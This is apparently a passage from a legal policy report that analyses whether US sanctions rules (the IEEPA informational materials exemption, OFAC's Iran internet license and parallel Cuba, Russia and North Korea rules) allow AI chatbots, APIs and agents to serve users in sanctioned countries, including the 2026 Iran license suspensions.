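People who deny that model output is speech usually argue that nobody means anything by it. Lawyers for the mother suing Character.AI in Florida cited an old appeals court decision in which the judges declined to consider the free speech rights of a talking cat named Blackie. The National Constitution Center's *Lawsuit analyzes First Amendment protection for AI chatbots in civil case* reports that Character.AI's lawyers called the comparison "misplaced".

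*AI + 1A* (Barthold, 2026), a paper for the think tank TechFreedom, makes the fullest case for First Amendment protection. Barthold first argues from the listener's rights. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law that made Americans return a postcard before the post office would deliver communist propaganda from abroad. If Americans may read a Chinese government magazine, Barthold argues, they may read what a model writes. Barthold also argues that companies make editorial choices when they select training data and decide how a model should behave.

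The listener argument is weak for exports. Lamont was an American who wanted to read a magazine in the United States, but the student is in Iran, and the Supreme Court held in *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society International* (2020) that foreign citizens outside US territory have no First Amendment rights. Americans may have an interest in reading what an Iranian journalist writes with an assistant's help, but little in an Iranian student's chemistry lesson.

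An AI company would therefore need to rely mostly on its own right to speak to people abroad. At a Capitol Hill panel in September 2026 (transcribed in NetCaucus, 2026), Barthold listed the companies' rights third, "very deliberately", after the rights to receive information and to use tools for speech. Megan Iorio of the Electronic Privacy Information Center said at the same event that some of what developers do is expressive but a lot of it is not.

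Trial courts also disagree about whether the First Amendment protects automated choices on social media. In December 2025, a federal judge blocked an Arkansas law against harmful platform designs and algorithms because it probably violated the First Amendment, according to Bloomberg Law's *Arkansas Social Media Safety Law Blocked in Another Win for Tech* (2025). But in August 2026, Davila refused to block California's restrictions on personalized feeds (*Order Denying Motions for Preliminary Injunction*, 2026). Techdirt's *Federal Court Rules That Blocking Speech Is Protected By The First Amendment* (2026) criticized that ruling for protecting platforms' decisions to remove posts but not their decisions to recommend them.

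The government has been reluctant to say how far the exemption reaches. In 2025, plaintiffs argued that sanctions barring services to the prosecutor of the International Criminal Court restricted their speech. The government answered that IEEPA prevents the sanctions order from prohibiting the transmission of information. The plaintiffs objected in a reply brief that the government had never clearly conceded that the exemption applied to them (ACLU, 2025).

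The exemption does not depend entirely on whether model output is speech, because Congress wrote "any information", and information does not need a speaker. A table of temperatures is information even if a machine recorded every figure. A ruling that model output is not speech would weaken the company's case, particularly before a judge who follows Ryskamp, but the words of the statute would still support the company.

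### From an e-book to an agent

An e-book is the easiest case because it is finished before the customer pays and every buyer gets the same text. Selling one is exempt whether the buyer is an Iranian reader or an Iranian ministry.

A search engine answers a request by selecting existing pages and ordering them in a new list, but it writes little or nothing itself. The pages are plainly information, and a court would probably treat the list the same way, but OFAC might not. When Taylor wrote in 2012, OFAC's earlier guidance on electronic information services was unfavorable enough that a refusal to exempt social media would not have been surprising.

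In machine translation, the user supplies the content and the assistant puts it into new words. Congress protected information "regardless of format", and a company could argue that a translation changes only a document's form. But OFAC's 2004 publishing license expressly allows Americans to add translations, so OFAC has treated translation as something that needs permission. A faithful translation could reasonably be considered exempt or not.

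An essay written to order fails OFAC's test because it didn't exist before the user asked for it and was tailored to the request. Under the statute's wording alone, the essay is still information, and whether it is exempt might depend on what the user asked for. An essay on the causes of the First World War draws on common knowledge and would be useful to many readers, whereas a plan for expanding the user's own factory is business consulting, which OFAC's rule explicitly excludes from the exemption.

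Working code is both text and instructions for a machine. A ten-line example that explains a sorting method is much like a page from a programming textbook, but a finished application is software, and OFAC's rule does not extend the exemption to exports of software subject to the EAR. The Justice Department's 2025 rule on transfers of sensitive personal data limited the exemption for information to expressive material, which suggests that the government would also resist treating functional code as information in other regulatory programs.

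An agent that completes a task is outside the exemption on almost any reading. If it repairs a website or books a flight, the user receives the repair or the booking, and any text produced along the way is incidental. At the September panel, Kate Ruane of the Center for Democracy & Technology similarly called agents that act in the world an open question, even for people who think chatbot output involves protected speech. In August 2026 the federal appeals court for the western states held that under the federal hacking law, a person does the "accessing", not an AI agent. Techdirt noted that it is hard to identify that person. A sanctions case would raise a similar problem when an agent works on the company's computers at the user's direction, and OFAC would have good grounds to call that work the company's service.

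OFAC's reading probably exempts the search result but not the translation. A court that looked only at the statute might exempt the essay but not the finished application. Under either reading, one conversation can include both exempt and non-exempt answers within a few minutes, so a company that relied on the exemption would have to sort answers one by one or limit what Iranian accounts can do.

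### The five users

The student has the strongest claim of the five to the exemption. A general explanation of acids is information in the ordinary sense, and it changes little from one student to the next. A court that did not defer to OFAC could well find it exempt. OFAC's published test suggests it is not, though nobody has settled whether a standard explanation becomes "tailored" because a model composes it on request. The exemption has mattered more to this student since August 2026, when OFAC suspended its general license for certain educational services to Iran.

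The journalist's request to check a document against published sources resembles search and is probably exempt. The translation request is a closer call, but if the document is a manuscript for publication, the 2004 publishing license may make the exemption unnecessary. OFAC did not include that license in its August suspension, but no one has tested whether the license covers automated translation at the writer's own request.

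The start-up's claim is weak. It pays for continuing access to a model, which it builds into a product, and it supplies the instructions and data that shape the output. These facts are close to those in *Amirnazmi*, apart from the state-owned customer. Some individual answers may be information, but the start-up is buying the ability to produce more of them. A court would probably call that a service, although no court has ruled on a programming interface.

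Whether the exemption covers the ministry employee's use depends on the task. The exemption has no exception for government readers, so any general explanation that is exempt for the student is also exempt for the ministry. Anyone who defends access on this ground has to accept that result. The exemption probably does not cover drafting policy papers for the ministry, because that is tailored work for a blocked government.

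The user with the security agent has almost no claim to the exemption for the search itself, because the search is work on particular software. The report of the flaws is harder to classify. It is information, and it is complete once the agent has finished. But the agent wrote it at the user's request, and some technical reports may come under the statute's exception for controlled exports. Neither OFAC nor any court has said whether such a report could be exempt when the search that produced it was not.

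### How a company could get a ruling

Taylor described three options for "Blabber", an imaginary social network, in a passage that Collin David Anderson quotes in a message to a Stanford mailing list. Blabber could serve everyone and hope that OFAC did nothing, as Twitter had apparently done without penalty. It could ask OFAC for an interpretive letter. Or it could sue for a declaration that the rules were invalid as applied to social media, arguing, among other things, that OFAC arbitrarily allowed services for publishing in print while presumptively forbidding services for publishing online.

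An AI company has the same choices in 2026. The presumption of denial OFAC adopted in September applies to license applications, so it does not formally prevent a company from asking whether an activity is exempt. But the answer may be unfavorable, and if the company then continued the activity, prosecutors could more easily show that it acted willfully.

Anderson thought Taylor's argument was useful but doubted that OFAC would adopt it. He thought the constructive course was to set aside the question of presidential power and start with general licenses for commercial services and hardware.

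## The internet licenses for Iran from 2010 to 2026

OFAC had already begun to license internet services for Iran when Anderson recommended that approach. It issued the first general license in March 2010, for free services only, and over the next fourteen years extended it to paid services, hardware and cloud computing. In August 2026 the Treasury started suspending other Iran licenses in a campaign called Operation Economic Outcast. The internet license has very probably survived, though OFAC hasn't said so outright in any of its notices about the suspensions.

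| What the license covered | 2010 rule | Licenses D (2013) and D-1 (2014) | License D-2 (2022) | Section 560.540 since May 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free communication services | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Paid services | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Phones, computers and other hardware | No | Listed items | Listed items | Listed items, with a limit on computing power |
| Cloud services that support communication | Not expressly | Not expressly | Yes | Yes |
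| Only "personal" communications | Yes | Yes | No | No |

### Free services for personal use

During the protests over Iran's presidential election of June 2009, the State Department wanted Iranians to keep their access to Twitter, but the Iran sanctions rules did not yet have a general license for such services. OFAC added one on March 10, 2010, as section 560.540. OFAC later wrote in the Federal Register that the license was meant to "foster and support the free flow of information to individual Iranian citizens".

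The new section let American companies provide services "incident to the exchange of personal communications over the Internet", meaning services that people use to communicate or that support their communication. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Exportation of certain services and software incident to Internet-based communications* (2014) gives instant messaging, email, social networking, photo sharing, web browsing and blogging as examples.

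The license covered only services and software that were free and available to the public. A company that wanted to charge needed a specific license, which OFAC granted case by case. An Iranian could therefore have a free email account but not a paid one with more storage, unless the provider had a specific license. The general license also excluded hardware, including the phones and computers people needed to use the services.

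In 2012, OFAC published its *Interpretive Guidance and Statement of Licensing Policy on Internet Freedom in Iran*, which explained the 2010 license and described further activities for which companies could seek specific licenses. This gave applicants a better idea of what OFAC might approve, but each company still had to apply separately. Later general licenses replaced only part of this policy, according to a commentary published with the document on sanctions.org.

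### Paid services and hardware

On May 30, 2013, OFAC issued General License D after consulting the State and Commerce departments. It closed the main gap in the 2010 rule by allowing paid versions of the same services and software. OFAC's history of the licenses does not include a reason for the license, although Iran was two weeks from another presidential election.

It also allowed hardware for the first time. An annex listed the permitted items, and OFAC made only minor technical changes to it over the next nine years. The list includes mobile phones, personal computers, home satellite terminals, antivirus programs, and tools for avoiding censorship and tracking. These tools include virtual private networks (VPNs), which send a user's traffic through a server elsewhere so that local censors cannot easily see or block it.

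The list shows that OFAC had come to believe that communication depends on equipment and protection as well as websites. A messaging service is little use to someone without a phone, and it can endanger a protester if the police have infected their phone with tracking software.

General License D-1 replaced D on February 7, 2014. OFAC described it as clarifying parts of D and adding permissions for certain hardware, software and services. Some of these permissions allowed travelers to bring a phone or laptop back to the United States after taking it to Iran under a license. The general ban on Iranian trade might otherwise have prohibited this as an import from Iran.

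Both licenses kept the word "personal", so companies had to consider why people were communicating. A video call between cousins was clearly personal, but a call between a journalist and an editor, or between two members of a trade union, was harder to classify. Companies usually could not tell whether a call was personal without examining what their users said, which is the kind of surveillance the licenses were meant to help Iranians avoid.

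License D-1 stayed in force for more than eight years. In that time, video meetings, online courses and shared documents became common, and many internet services moved to rented cloud servers, but the license's examples still reflected the internet of 2010.

### Mahsa Amini's death and General License D-2

In September 2022 Mahsa Amini, a young Iranian woman, died in the custody of the morality police, and protests spread across the country. On September 21 the Iranian government cut off the internet for most of its 80 million people, according to a U.S. Treasury press release (2022). OFAC issued General License D-2 two days later.

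The Treasury gave two reasons for the new license. It said the rules had to catch up with changes in technology since D-1, and Wally Adeyemo, the deputy secretary, said the license would help Iranians "counter the government's efforts to surveil and censor them". The license could not restore a connection that the Iranian government had cut, but it could remove a legal obstacle for companies whose services Iranians could still reach.

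License D-2 made three main changes:

- It dropped the word "personal", so companies no longer had to check that communications were personal. The Treasury noted that similar licenses in other sanctions programs already worked this way.
- It added social media platforms, collaboration platforms, video conferencing, online games, e-learning platforms, automated translation, web maps and user authentication to the examples.
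- It expressly allowed cloud services that support these activities, or that support any other transaction which the Iran rules permit or exempt.

The change on cloud services dealt with a problem of indirect supply. Suppose a German company runs a messaging app for Iranians on computers rented from an American cloud provider. The provider has no contract with anyone in Iran, but its machines carry the messages, so it may be supplying a service there indirectly. A cautious provider might therefore have refused to serve the German company, even though the American rules favored messaging apps.

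License D-2 also encouraged Iranian programmers to write their own tools against censorship and surveillance. It expanded the policy under which OFAC would consider specific licenses for such work, though it did not permit all of it in advance. The Treasury explained that many Iranians relied on homegrown apps to get around domestic controls.

OFAC issued General License D-2 about two months before ChatGPT was released, and the license's examples include automated translation but not AI assistants. OFAC kept the requirement that a service be "incident to" communication, which excluded some ordinary business software.

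### OFAC's guidance on cloud services and business software

The Treasury promised further guidance when it issued D-2, and OFAC published FAQs on its website, including guidance issued in 2023. The site gives only the date each answer was last revised, May 2024, so it does not show which wording dates from 2023.

Under the revised answers, when an American cloud provider's customers outside Iran serve people inside it, the provider must use information it has in the ordinary course of business to confirm that the customer is not a blocked person and that the customer's service falls within a permitted category. OFAC does not generally expect the provider to investigate each end user or how they use the service. If the customer offers Iranians a VPN or a news site, for example, the provider does not have to ask whether each person is using it to communicate.

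By contrast, OFAC does not normally regard payroll software as serving communication, so a cloud provider that supports a payroll product for Iran has to consider whether it is helping with a prohibited export. The guidance similarly places office software suites and desktop publishing programs within the license but excludes enterprise management software, which a company may sell to Iranians only if some other license applies.

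These distinctions also apply to each program in a software bundle, so if one qualifies and another does not, the company needs a separate legal basis for the second. This rule is manageable when the seller can remove a program, but it is harder to apply to a single product with many uses.

Companies that sell to Iran must also take "reasonable, risk-based measures" to avoid dealing with blocked persons, including those OFAC has not listed. They may not employ people in Iran to help with sales, keep a sales office there or pay an Iranian marketing firm. They may send finished advertisements, to the extent these count as exempt informational materials.

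Payment remained difficult after License D allowed companies to charge. American banks may process transfers for licensed services, but may not debit or credit an Iranian account to do so. A customer could therefore lack an easy way to pay even when the sale was lawful.

### The 2024 rule and its limit on computers

On May 17, 2024, OFAC wrote the terms of D-2 into section 560.540, with some changes, and withdrew D-2 as a separate document. Since 2013, the section had been narrower than the licenses on OFAC's website, which permitted paid services. Anyone who read only the regulations would have concluded that those services still needed a specific license.

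Some published texts continued to reflect the older rules. FindLaw's *Exportation of certain services and software incident to Internet-based communications* (2025), a copy of section 560.540, still required specific licenses for paid services more than seven months after OFAC had rewritten the section. Even in the official regulations, as the eCFR displayed them in August 2026, a note in the section on exempt transactions still described section 560.540 as a license for "personal communications".

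The 2024 rule allowed technicians outside Iran to install, repair or replace licensed hardware and software. For instance, an Iranian could take a broken phone to Turkey, and an American company could arrange its repair there. The rule did not let technicians work inside Iran, and sending spare parts there still required a specific license.

OFAC (2024) made one important reduction by limiting the laptops, tablets and similar devices on its list to one weighted teraflop of computing power from mid-June 2024. Weighted teraflops are an export-control measure based on how many trillion calculations a machine can do each second. OFAC was concerned that buyers could link many faster machines into a powerful computer. Its earlier conditions had mostly covered who would use the equipment and for what kind of communication.

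The section depends on export controls in other ways too. American software qualifies only if it belongs to one of the EAR's less sensitive classes or is public enough to fall outside the EAR. One of these classes is EAR99, which covers items that have no entry of their own on the control list. The section also does not authorize anything that needs a license under part 744 of the EAR, which restricts certain uses and users. Commerce could therefore remove an AI model from OFAC's license by controlling the model more strictly, without any action by OFAC.

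The rule treats the Iranian government differently from private users but does not exclude it entirely. Officials may use communication services and software that are free and publicly available. Companies may not knowingly supply the government with paid versions, and the section does not permit supplying other blocked persons. The section also excludes web hosting for commercial companies in Iran, even private ones with no connection to the state.

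### Operation Economic Outcast

On August 24, 2026, after a US military campaign against Iran, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced Operation Economic Outcast. The White House's *Operation Economic Outcast* (2026) describes the operation's aim as cutting "every remaining economic lifeline" of the Islamic Republic. Bessent promised a "zero-leakage approach" and said Iran had to choose between isolation with "a subsistence economy" and a return to normal relations.

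That day OFAC suspended five general licenses indefinitely. Davis Polk's *U.S. continues to ratchet up sanctions against trade with Iran* (2026), a briefing from a law firm, explains what each had allowed:

- Section 560.544 let American universities with programs in third countries hire Iranian teachers and enroll Iranian students in certain subjects, mainly the humanities, social sciences, law and business.
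- Section 560.550 allowed families and other private persons to send noncommercial payments to or from Iran through American banks and brokers.
- Section 560.554 covered services connected with Iranians' participation in public conferences, performances and exhibitions outside Iran.
- General License F covered sports exchanges, both professional and amateur.
- General License G covered academic exchanges, including agreements with Iranian universities, entrance examinations and work against illiteracy in Iran.

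License G had also allowed American universities to teach certain undergraduate courses online to students in Iran. Its suspension did not remove e-learning platforms from section 560.540, which OFAC had interpreted as covering software for viewing courses, taking tests and receiving grades. The software may therefore remain lawful even though American universities can no longer rely on License G to teach through it.

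Suspending these licenses probably also narrowed section 560.540, although its wording did not change. The section allows cloud services that support any other transaction the Iran rules permit. When OFAC suspended the conference license, an American cloud company that hosted conference registrations for Iranians lost that basis for its work.

In the rule suspending the licenses, OFAC cited the Iranian government's disruption of energy markets, attacks on American partners, weapons programs, support for armed groups and attempts to make money from the Strait of Hormuz. It did not accuse students, athletes or families of abusing the licenses, or explain why it had chosen these five licenses. OFAC had apparently come to see exchanges with private Iranians as something it could withhold to pressure their government.

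The operation also extended an existing sanctions order to five more parts of Iran's economy, including technology. *OFAC Suspends General License J-1 and Grounds Iran's Aviation Sector* (Epstein, Connor and colleagues, 2026) explains that this lets the government quickly impose sanctions on companies in the sector. The extension did not automatically block every Iranian technology company, but it is a serious risk for private Iranian start-ups, because if OFAC blocked one, American suppliers could no longer rely on section 560.540 to serve it. OFAC could remove many users from the license in this way without suspending the license itself.

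On September 8 OFAC suspended four more permissions, all connected with aircraft or fuel:

- section 560.522, on payments for flying over Iran;
- section 560.528, a licensing policy for aircraft safety;
- section 560.529, on refueling and emergency repairs;
- General License J-1, which had let foreign airlines fly certain aircraft with American parts to Iran for short stays.

Most of the people affected had until September 23 to finish their transactions. That gave them fifteen days, as in August.

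### The presumption of denial

On August 24 OFAC still invited people who had relied on the suspended licenses to apply for specific licenses. On September 10 it replaced that invitation with the presumption of denial.

After the change, OFAC "immediately began denying the vast majority" of pending requests, according to the U.S. Treasury's *Operation Economic Outcast Strikes Iran's Global Terrorist Proxy Network*. The Treasury said the policy would last until Iran changed its conduct, and gave as examples the obstruction of the Strait of Hormuz, attacks on American personnel and partners in the Gulf, and the pursuit of nuclear and conventional weapons. Applicants have no control over that conduct, even if their own projects are unobjectionable.

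The presumption matters for work just beyond the limits of section 560.540. Paragraph (d) of that section still allows case-by-case licenses for work that supports internet freedom, including work by Iranian programmers to develop anti-surveillance software, and OFAC encouraged people to apply for them in its 2024 guidance.

Neither OFAC's announcement nor the Treasury's press release explains how the two policies fit together. OFAC used "such as" to introduce its examples of special circumstances, which include a risk to life, so other reasons might qualify. A developer could argue that an application for a secure messaging tool concerns a risk to life because the tool protects protesters from arrest or violence. But neither document lists internet freedom among the exceptions, so most applicants would have little reason to be confident that they qualify.

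### Whether section 560.540 still stands

The best evidence that the internet license is still in effect is that OFAC has not put it on its lists of suspensions. OFAC updated its full list on September 8 to include the aviation measures, and the license was still not on it.

Later announcements are weaker evidence for the same conclusion. Mr. Sanctions' *October 21, 2026* (2026) reports that OFAC issued two temporary licenses that day for ending dealings with newly sanctioned persons and ships. OFAC published its November 23 notice under the heading "Iran-related Designations", the term for adding names to the sanctions list. Neither announcement's heading mentions the internet license.

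Section 560.540 therefore very probably remained in force in early December 2026, but these notices do not fully confirm it. Davis Polk wrote that a number of Iran licenses remained in place, but its examples were humanitarian work, journalism and publishing, and it did not mention internet services. OFAC also amended other parts of the Iran rules in September. A company should check the current text of the section and OFAC's latest notices before relying on the license.

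In 2010 and 2022, the Treasury treated access to communication as help for Iranians against a government that censored them. In 2026, it wanted to deprive that government of money and outside contact. It might have kept the license because allowing a free messaging app fits both aims, since the app sends Iran no dollars and can weaken its censorship. The same reasoning could have protected online courses, but OFAC suspended the license for those.

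Writing the license into the regulations in 2024 did not protect it from suspension. The August 2026 rule suspended sections of the regulations on the same day and in the same way as licenses on OFAC's website. In both 2024 and 2026, OFAC relied on a foreign affairs exception that allows it to act without first asking for public comment.

Steptoe's *Treasury Launches New Broad Iran Sanctions Initiative and Expands Secondary Sanctions Risk* describes the suspensions as a sign that the Treasury is willing to reconsider even long-standing permissions. Davis Polk expects further suspensions or designations if the conflict with Iran continues. If OFAC suspended section 560.540 and followed the pattern of August and September, an American company that serves Iranians under that section would have about two weeks to stop.

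## Whether the Iran license covers an AI assistant

Neither Section 560.540 nor OFAC's FAQs on it mention AI, although OFAC last revised the FAQs in May 2024, a year and a half after ChatGPT's release. A company that wants to serve Iranians under the license therefore has to argue from the license's general wording, and whether it is covered depends on what it supplies. The license lists automated translation, so it easily covers an assistant that translates a message, but it probably doesn't cover an agent that writes software.

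### The wording of the section

The Code of Federal Regulations' *Certain services, software, and hardware incident to communications* applies the license only "to the extent that such transactions are not exempt". A company can therefore rely on the informational materials exemption for some answers and on the license for the rest.

Paragraph (a)(1) matters most for hosted access. It permits "services incident to the exchange of communications over the internet", whether free or paid. The section does not define the phrase, but in ordinary usage one thing is incident to another if it accompanies or helps it. The examples include email, chat, web browsing, online games, maps and login services. OFAC calls them "illustrative but not exhaustive" in its FAQs, so a service can qualify without being listed.

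The same paragraph's clause on cloud services can cover a service that has little to do with communication, because it also applies to services that support any other activity the Iran rules authorize or exempt. OFAC's examples of such activities include licensed publishing, the official business of certain international organizations, and sales of food and medicine. An Iranian writer who uses an assistant to prepare a manuscript for an American publisher could rely on the clause, because a separate license authorizes the publishing.

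The cloud clause might also help the company answer an objection to the exemption argument. OFAC could accept that an explanation of acids is information but object that generating it is a service. The company could reply that its computers provide a cloud service in support of an exempt transaction. Nobody has tested this reply, and it fails if OFAC can show that the transaction was never exempt because the text did not exist at the time.

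Paragraph (a)(2) covers software that is incident to communication or that "enables services incident to" it. The software must also belong to one of the permitted export-control classes. A chat page in a browser involves little such software, but a phone app is a program the user downloads.

For mobile apps, the company has an argument that does not depend on what "communication" means. Paragraph (a)(3) permits the items on an OFAC list, all of which OFAC has already determined to be incident to communications. Category 8 includes mobile apps in the permitted export classes, and OFAC states in its FAQs that the permission extends to "services necessary for the operation of such software". A chatbot app cannot work without the model behind it, so the company could argue that the license covers the hosted model too.

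This argument is too broad. A seller of payroll software could release an app and claim that the license covered its whole service, although OFAC has said that payroll software generally does not qualify. Coverage would also depend on whether a student used the app or opened the same chatbot in a browser. OFAC would probably answer that permission for an app does not extend to every remote service behind it, but the company has a reasonable case based on the text of the FAQs.

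Paragraph (b) excludes blocked persons, except for the Iranian government's use of free public services under paragraph (a)(6). It also excludes anything that needs a license under part 744 of the EAR, and it expressly applies that limit to information.

### Communicating with a machine

The company's opponents can argue that a person who uses a chatbot is not exchanging communications with anyone. OFAC's examples include "chat", but that is weak evidence against this argument, because the word appears beside email and instant messaging and OFAC almost certainly meant people writing to each other.

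Other examples help the company more because they do not require a second person. Someone who opens a web map or reads a news page exchanges data only with a company's computer. In 2024 OFAC published an FAQ on user authentication, which, as Baker McKenzie explains, covers services that log users in or verify their identity. OFAC treats logging in to an app store as incident to communication, even though it is not a conversation.

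OFAC's acceptance of office software also supports covering AI assistants, because people often use that software alone to write documents they never send. An assistant that drafts a letter does part of the same job. A chatbot that explains a chemistry problem and checks the student's answer is close to the course software that OFAC reads the license to cover.

When the U.S. Treasury widened the license in 2022, it said it had added maps, games, e-learning and translation because these tools have communication functions and often come with products the license already allows. Companies increasingly build assistants into such products, including browsers, messengers and office programs. It is less clear that a standalone chatbot has a communication function, unless it also lets users share conversations or write to each other.

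The main objection is that "communication" must have limits. If sending a request to a server and reading the reply were enough, every online service would qualify, including the payroll and other enterprise software that OFAC leaves out. The term must therefore require a closer connection with people writing, reading or speaking to one another, and many requests to an assistant lack that connection. A manager who uploads sales figures and asks which products to drop wants analysis, which the assistant happens to deliver as text.

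OFAC's guidance on Russia suggests how it might classify that request. The Iran license excludes enterprise management software but does not define it precisely. For a 2024 ban on certain software services, OFAC's Russia FAQs define the term to include business intelligence, project management and customer relations programs. That definition does not govern the Iran license, but an assistant that analyzes a firm's sales does some of what a business intelligence program does.

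OFAC could also point to its limit on the computing power of laptops for Iran. An Iranian user of a hosted model benefits from far more computing power than any laptop on OFAC's list provides. But OFAC adopted the limit because buyers might link machines together, which a chatbot user cannot do with the company's servers, and it put no similar limit on cloud services.

OFAC's silence about AI is weak evidence for either side. OFAC could have mentioned chatbots, which were already well known, when it revised 26 FAQs in May 2024. But the list of examples is not exhaustive, and OFAC has not said that it presumes an unlisted service falls outside the license.

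The license probably covers an ordinary chatbot. OFAC tends to classify a product by its general type rather than by its individual uses. For example, it accepts office suites, whose spreadsheets can hold a company's payroll, but rejects payroll programs, even though they may send messages to employees. A general chatbot is more like an office suite because it has many uses, and a large share of them involve reading and writing. However, this is a prediction about how OFAC would reason. Because liability is strict, OFAC could disagree and penalize a company that had reasonably relied on it.

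### From a messenger feature to an agent

An AI feature inside a licensed messenger has the strongest case for coverage if it translates messages, summarizes group conversations or suggests replies, because these functions directly help people communicate. Under OFAC's rule on bundles, however, adding a program to a licensed messenger does not automatically license that program. A general chatbot built into the messenger that answers questions about chemistry needs the same justification as a standalone one.

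If OFAC declines to classify a standalone chatbot as a whole, whether the license covers it may depend on the type of use. Translation, web search and help with a message fit the listed examples well. The guidance on e-learning gives some support for including tutoring, but there is little support for including business analysis. A company would have difficulty separating these uses because they can all occur in one conversation. OFAC has told cloud providers that it does not generally expect them to examine the final use of an authorized service, but that assurance applies only once the service is authorized.

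Charging a private user does not take the chatbot out of the license. But paid plans often add features, and those for building software or analyzing company data may need a separate legal basis. Payment matters more for the ministry employee. If a free public chatbot counts as a communication service, paragraph (a)(6) lets the employee use it at work, even to draft policy papers. This permission is probably broader than the exemption, which is unlikely to cover tailored work for the government. But the license no longer applies if the ministry buys a subscription and the company has reason to know who the customer is.

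A programming interface has many possible uses, so its status should depend on what the customer builds with it. OFAC has taken roughly this view for Cuba. *OFAC FAQ 1175*, as reproduced with commentary on sanctions.org, confirms that interface services may qualify when they are incident to communication, and gives maps, social media and e-learning as examples. According to the commentary, the same reasoning probably applies to section 560.540, because the Iran license uses the same phrase. On that view, an American company could supply a model for an Iranian start-up's translation app but not for its payroll product.

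OFAC's Iran guidance on what cloud providers must check covers customers outside Iran that serve people inside it, so it does not clearly protect a provider whose customer is itself Iranian. The license also excludes hosting the websites of commercial entities in Iran. Answering requests from the start-up's website is not hosting it, but an AI company that also ran the site on its own servers would probably fall within the exclusion.

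The case for coverage is weakest for the coding agent. Paragraph (d) reserves some activities for specific licenses. According to OFAC's FAQs, these include exporting certain software development tools to Iranians who want to write anti-censorship apps. If OFAC requires a specific license for tools that serve the Iran license's own purpose, it is unlikely to consider a general coding agent covered. A specific license for the agent would be hard to get, because applications have faced a presumption of denial since September 2026.

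An agent that looks for security flaws could reasonably fit OFAC's category for antivirus and anti-malware software when it checks a journalist's phone for spyware. The fit is weaker when it searches a web server for unknown weaknesses, because an attacker could also use the results. Even if OFAC accepted the agent as protective software, part 744 of the EAR could still require a license from Commerce.

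### Cuba, Russia and North Korea

The Cuba permission, section 515.578, uses almost the same list of communication services as the Iran license. OFAC rewrote it on May 29, 2024, twelve days after rewriting the Iran section. OFAC's *Cuban Assets Control Regulations* (2024) also permit "software design, business consulting, information technology management services" and cloud services, as long as these support communication over the internet. The corresponding part of the Iran license mentions only cloud services. Because OFAC rewrote the two sections so close together, a court could reasonably infer that it left the other services out of the Iran license on purpose.

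This difference would help a Cuban start-up that wants an agent to design or maintain a messaging app, but not a payroll product. OFAC's *What types of internet-based services are authorized under general license?* counts software-as-a-service (programs that run on the provider's computers) as a cloud service, but only when it supports the exchange of communications. The Iran license is wider on this point because its cloud clause also covers other authorized and exempt transactions.

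Cuban businesses also have some practical advantages. The 2024 rule let independent entrepreneurs with up to 100 employees hold American bank accounts for authorized transactions, making it easier to pay for an API. According to Baker McKenzie's *OFAC Amends the Cuban Assets Control Regulations*, providers may reasonably rely on what customers tell them in the ordinary course of business, unless they know or have reason to know that a transaction is unauthorized. *OFAC FAQ 1177* addresses a restriction that limits certain Cuban officials and Communist Party members to services that are widely available at no cost.

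The Cuba sanctions of May 2026 did not remove these permissions. OFAC's *Transactions Authorized Pursuant to the Cuban Assets Control Regulations* (2026) permits transactions under the new executive order if the older regulations authorize or exempt them.

Unlike the sanctions on Iran, US sanctions on Russia do not forbid services to the whole country, so an ordinary Russian student usually needs no license to use a chatbot. The communications license, General License 25G, matters when some other Russia sanction would prohibit the service. The October 30, 2024 version of OFAC's *Authorizing Transactions Related to Telecommunications and Certain Internet-Based Communications* repeats the familiar examples and adds web hosting and domain names. According to *OFAC FAQ 1040*, the license also covers people and organizations blocked under the main Russia order, except for thirteen named entities,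 including the broadcasters Channel One and NTV. Iran's license is much stricter toward most blocked persons.

Since September 2024, however, OFAC has barred American companies from providing IT consultancy and design services to anyone in Russia, with exceptions such as services for software that Commerce allows. These services include advising on systems security and writing code for custom applications. OFAC also banned support and cloud services for enterprise management and design software. It still permits free public web applications such as email, spreadsheets and documents, and it does not treat the retail sale of off-the-shelf software as consultancy.

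OFAC wrote these definitions with consultants and software firms in mind, but they fit many of an agent's tasks well. If a court treated the agent's work as the AI company's service, building a custom application for a Russian business would probably violate the ban. A standard programming interface looks more like an off-the-shelf product, at least until the company adapts its model to the customer's systems.

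The wording is narrower for Crimea. In February 2026, the federal regulations that contain the Crimea embargo still referred to "personal communications", a limit that OFAC removed for Iran in 2022. It would therefore be harder to argue that the license covers a Crimean user who asks a chatbot for business advice than an Iranian who asks the same question.

North Korea's rules have no counterpart to section 560.540. A telecommunications license in the Code of Federal Regulations (2018) permits transactions "necessary for the receipt and transmission of telecommunications", but not the sale of equipment or network capacity. It might allow a phone company to carry messages to Pyongyang, but it does not authorize an AI company to write them. Another license covers dealings incident to goods, software and technology that Commerce has authorized for export to North Korea. That could help with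 an authorized download, but not with answers generated on a company's servers.

The table leaves out the informational materials exemption, which might protect some answers in all four countries. It also assumes that no export-control license is needed.

| User | Iran | Cuba | Russia | North Korea |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student using free chat | Probably permitted | Probably permitted | Permitted | Not permitted |
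| Journalist translating and checking a document | Translation permitted; checking probably permitted | Translation permitted; checking probably permitted | Permitted, unless for one of the thirteen excluded entities | Not permitted |
| Start-up using a paid interface | Probably permitted for communication products only | Same limit, with clearer guidance | Probably permitted for standard access, but not custom development | Not permitted |
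| Ministry employee at work | Probably permitted if free to the public | Probably permitted if free to the public | Probably permitted, free or paid | Not permitted |
| User of a security agent | Probably not permitted | Possibly permitted to protect a communication service | Probably not permitted | Not permitted |

### What OFAC could clarify

OFAC could settle most of the Iran questions in one more FAQ, without rewriting the license. Most importantly, it would need to state whether a service can qualify when the user communicates only with a machine. If OFAC confirmed only that the license covers "AI tools that support communication," companies and OFAC could still disagree about whether it covers answering a student's chemistry question.

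In its answer, OFAC would also have to separate general chat from agents and explain how to judge a programming interface. It would need to state whether officials may use a free chatbot for government work, because the present text appears to allow it. The answer could cover only what OFAC controls, so if Commerce required an export license for a model, OFAC's permission would not replace it.

If OFAC decided to permit ordinary use, the paragraph might read:

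> Section 560.540 authorizes free or paid access to a generally available AI assistant that runs outside Iran and answers requests with text, images or sound, whether or not the user is communicating with another person. It also authorizes access through a programming interface if the customer's product is itself authorized or exempt. The provider may rely on the customer's description of the product unless it knows or has reason to know that the description is wrong. The Government of Iran may use only versions that are free to the public, but it may use them for official work. Other blocked persons may not use any version. The section does not authorize custom software development, anything that requires a license from the Department of Commerce, or tasks that an agent performs on computer systems, such as searching for security flaws.

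## Whether access to a frontier model is an export of a controlled capability

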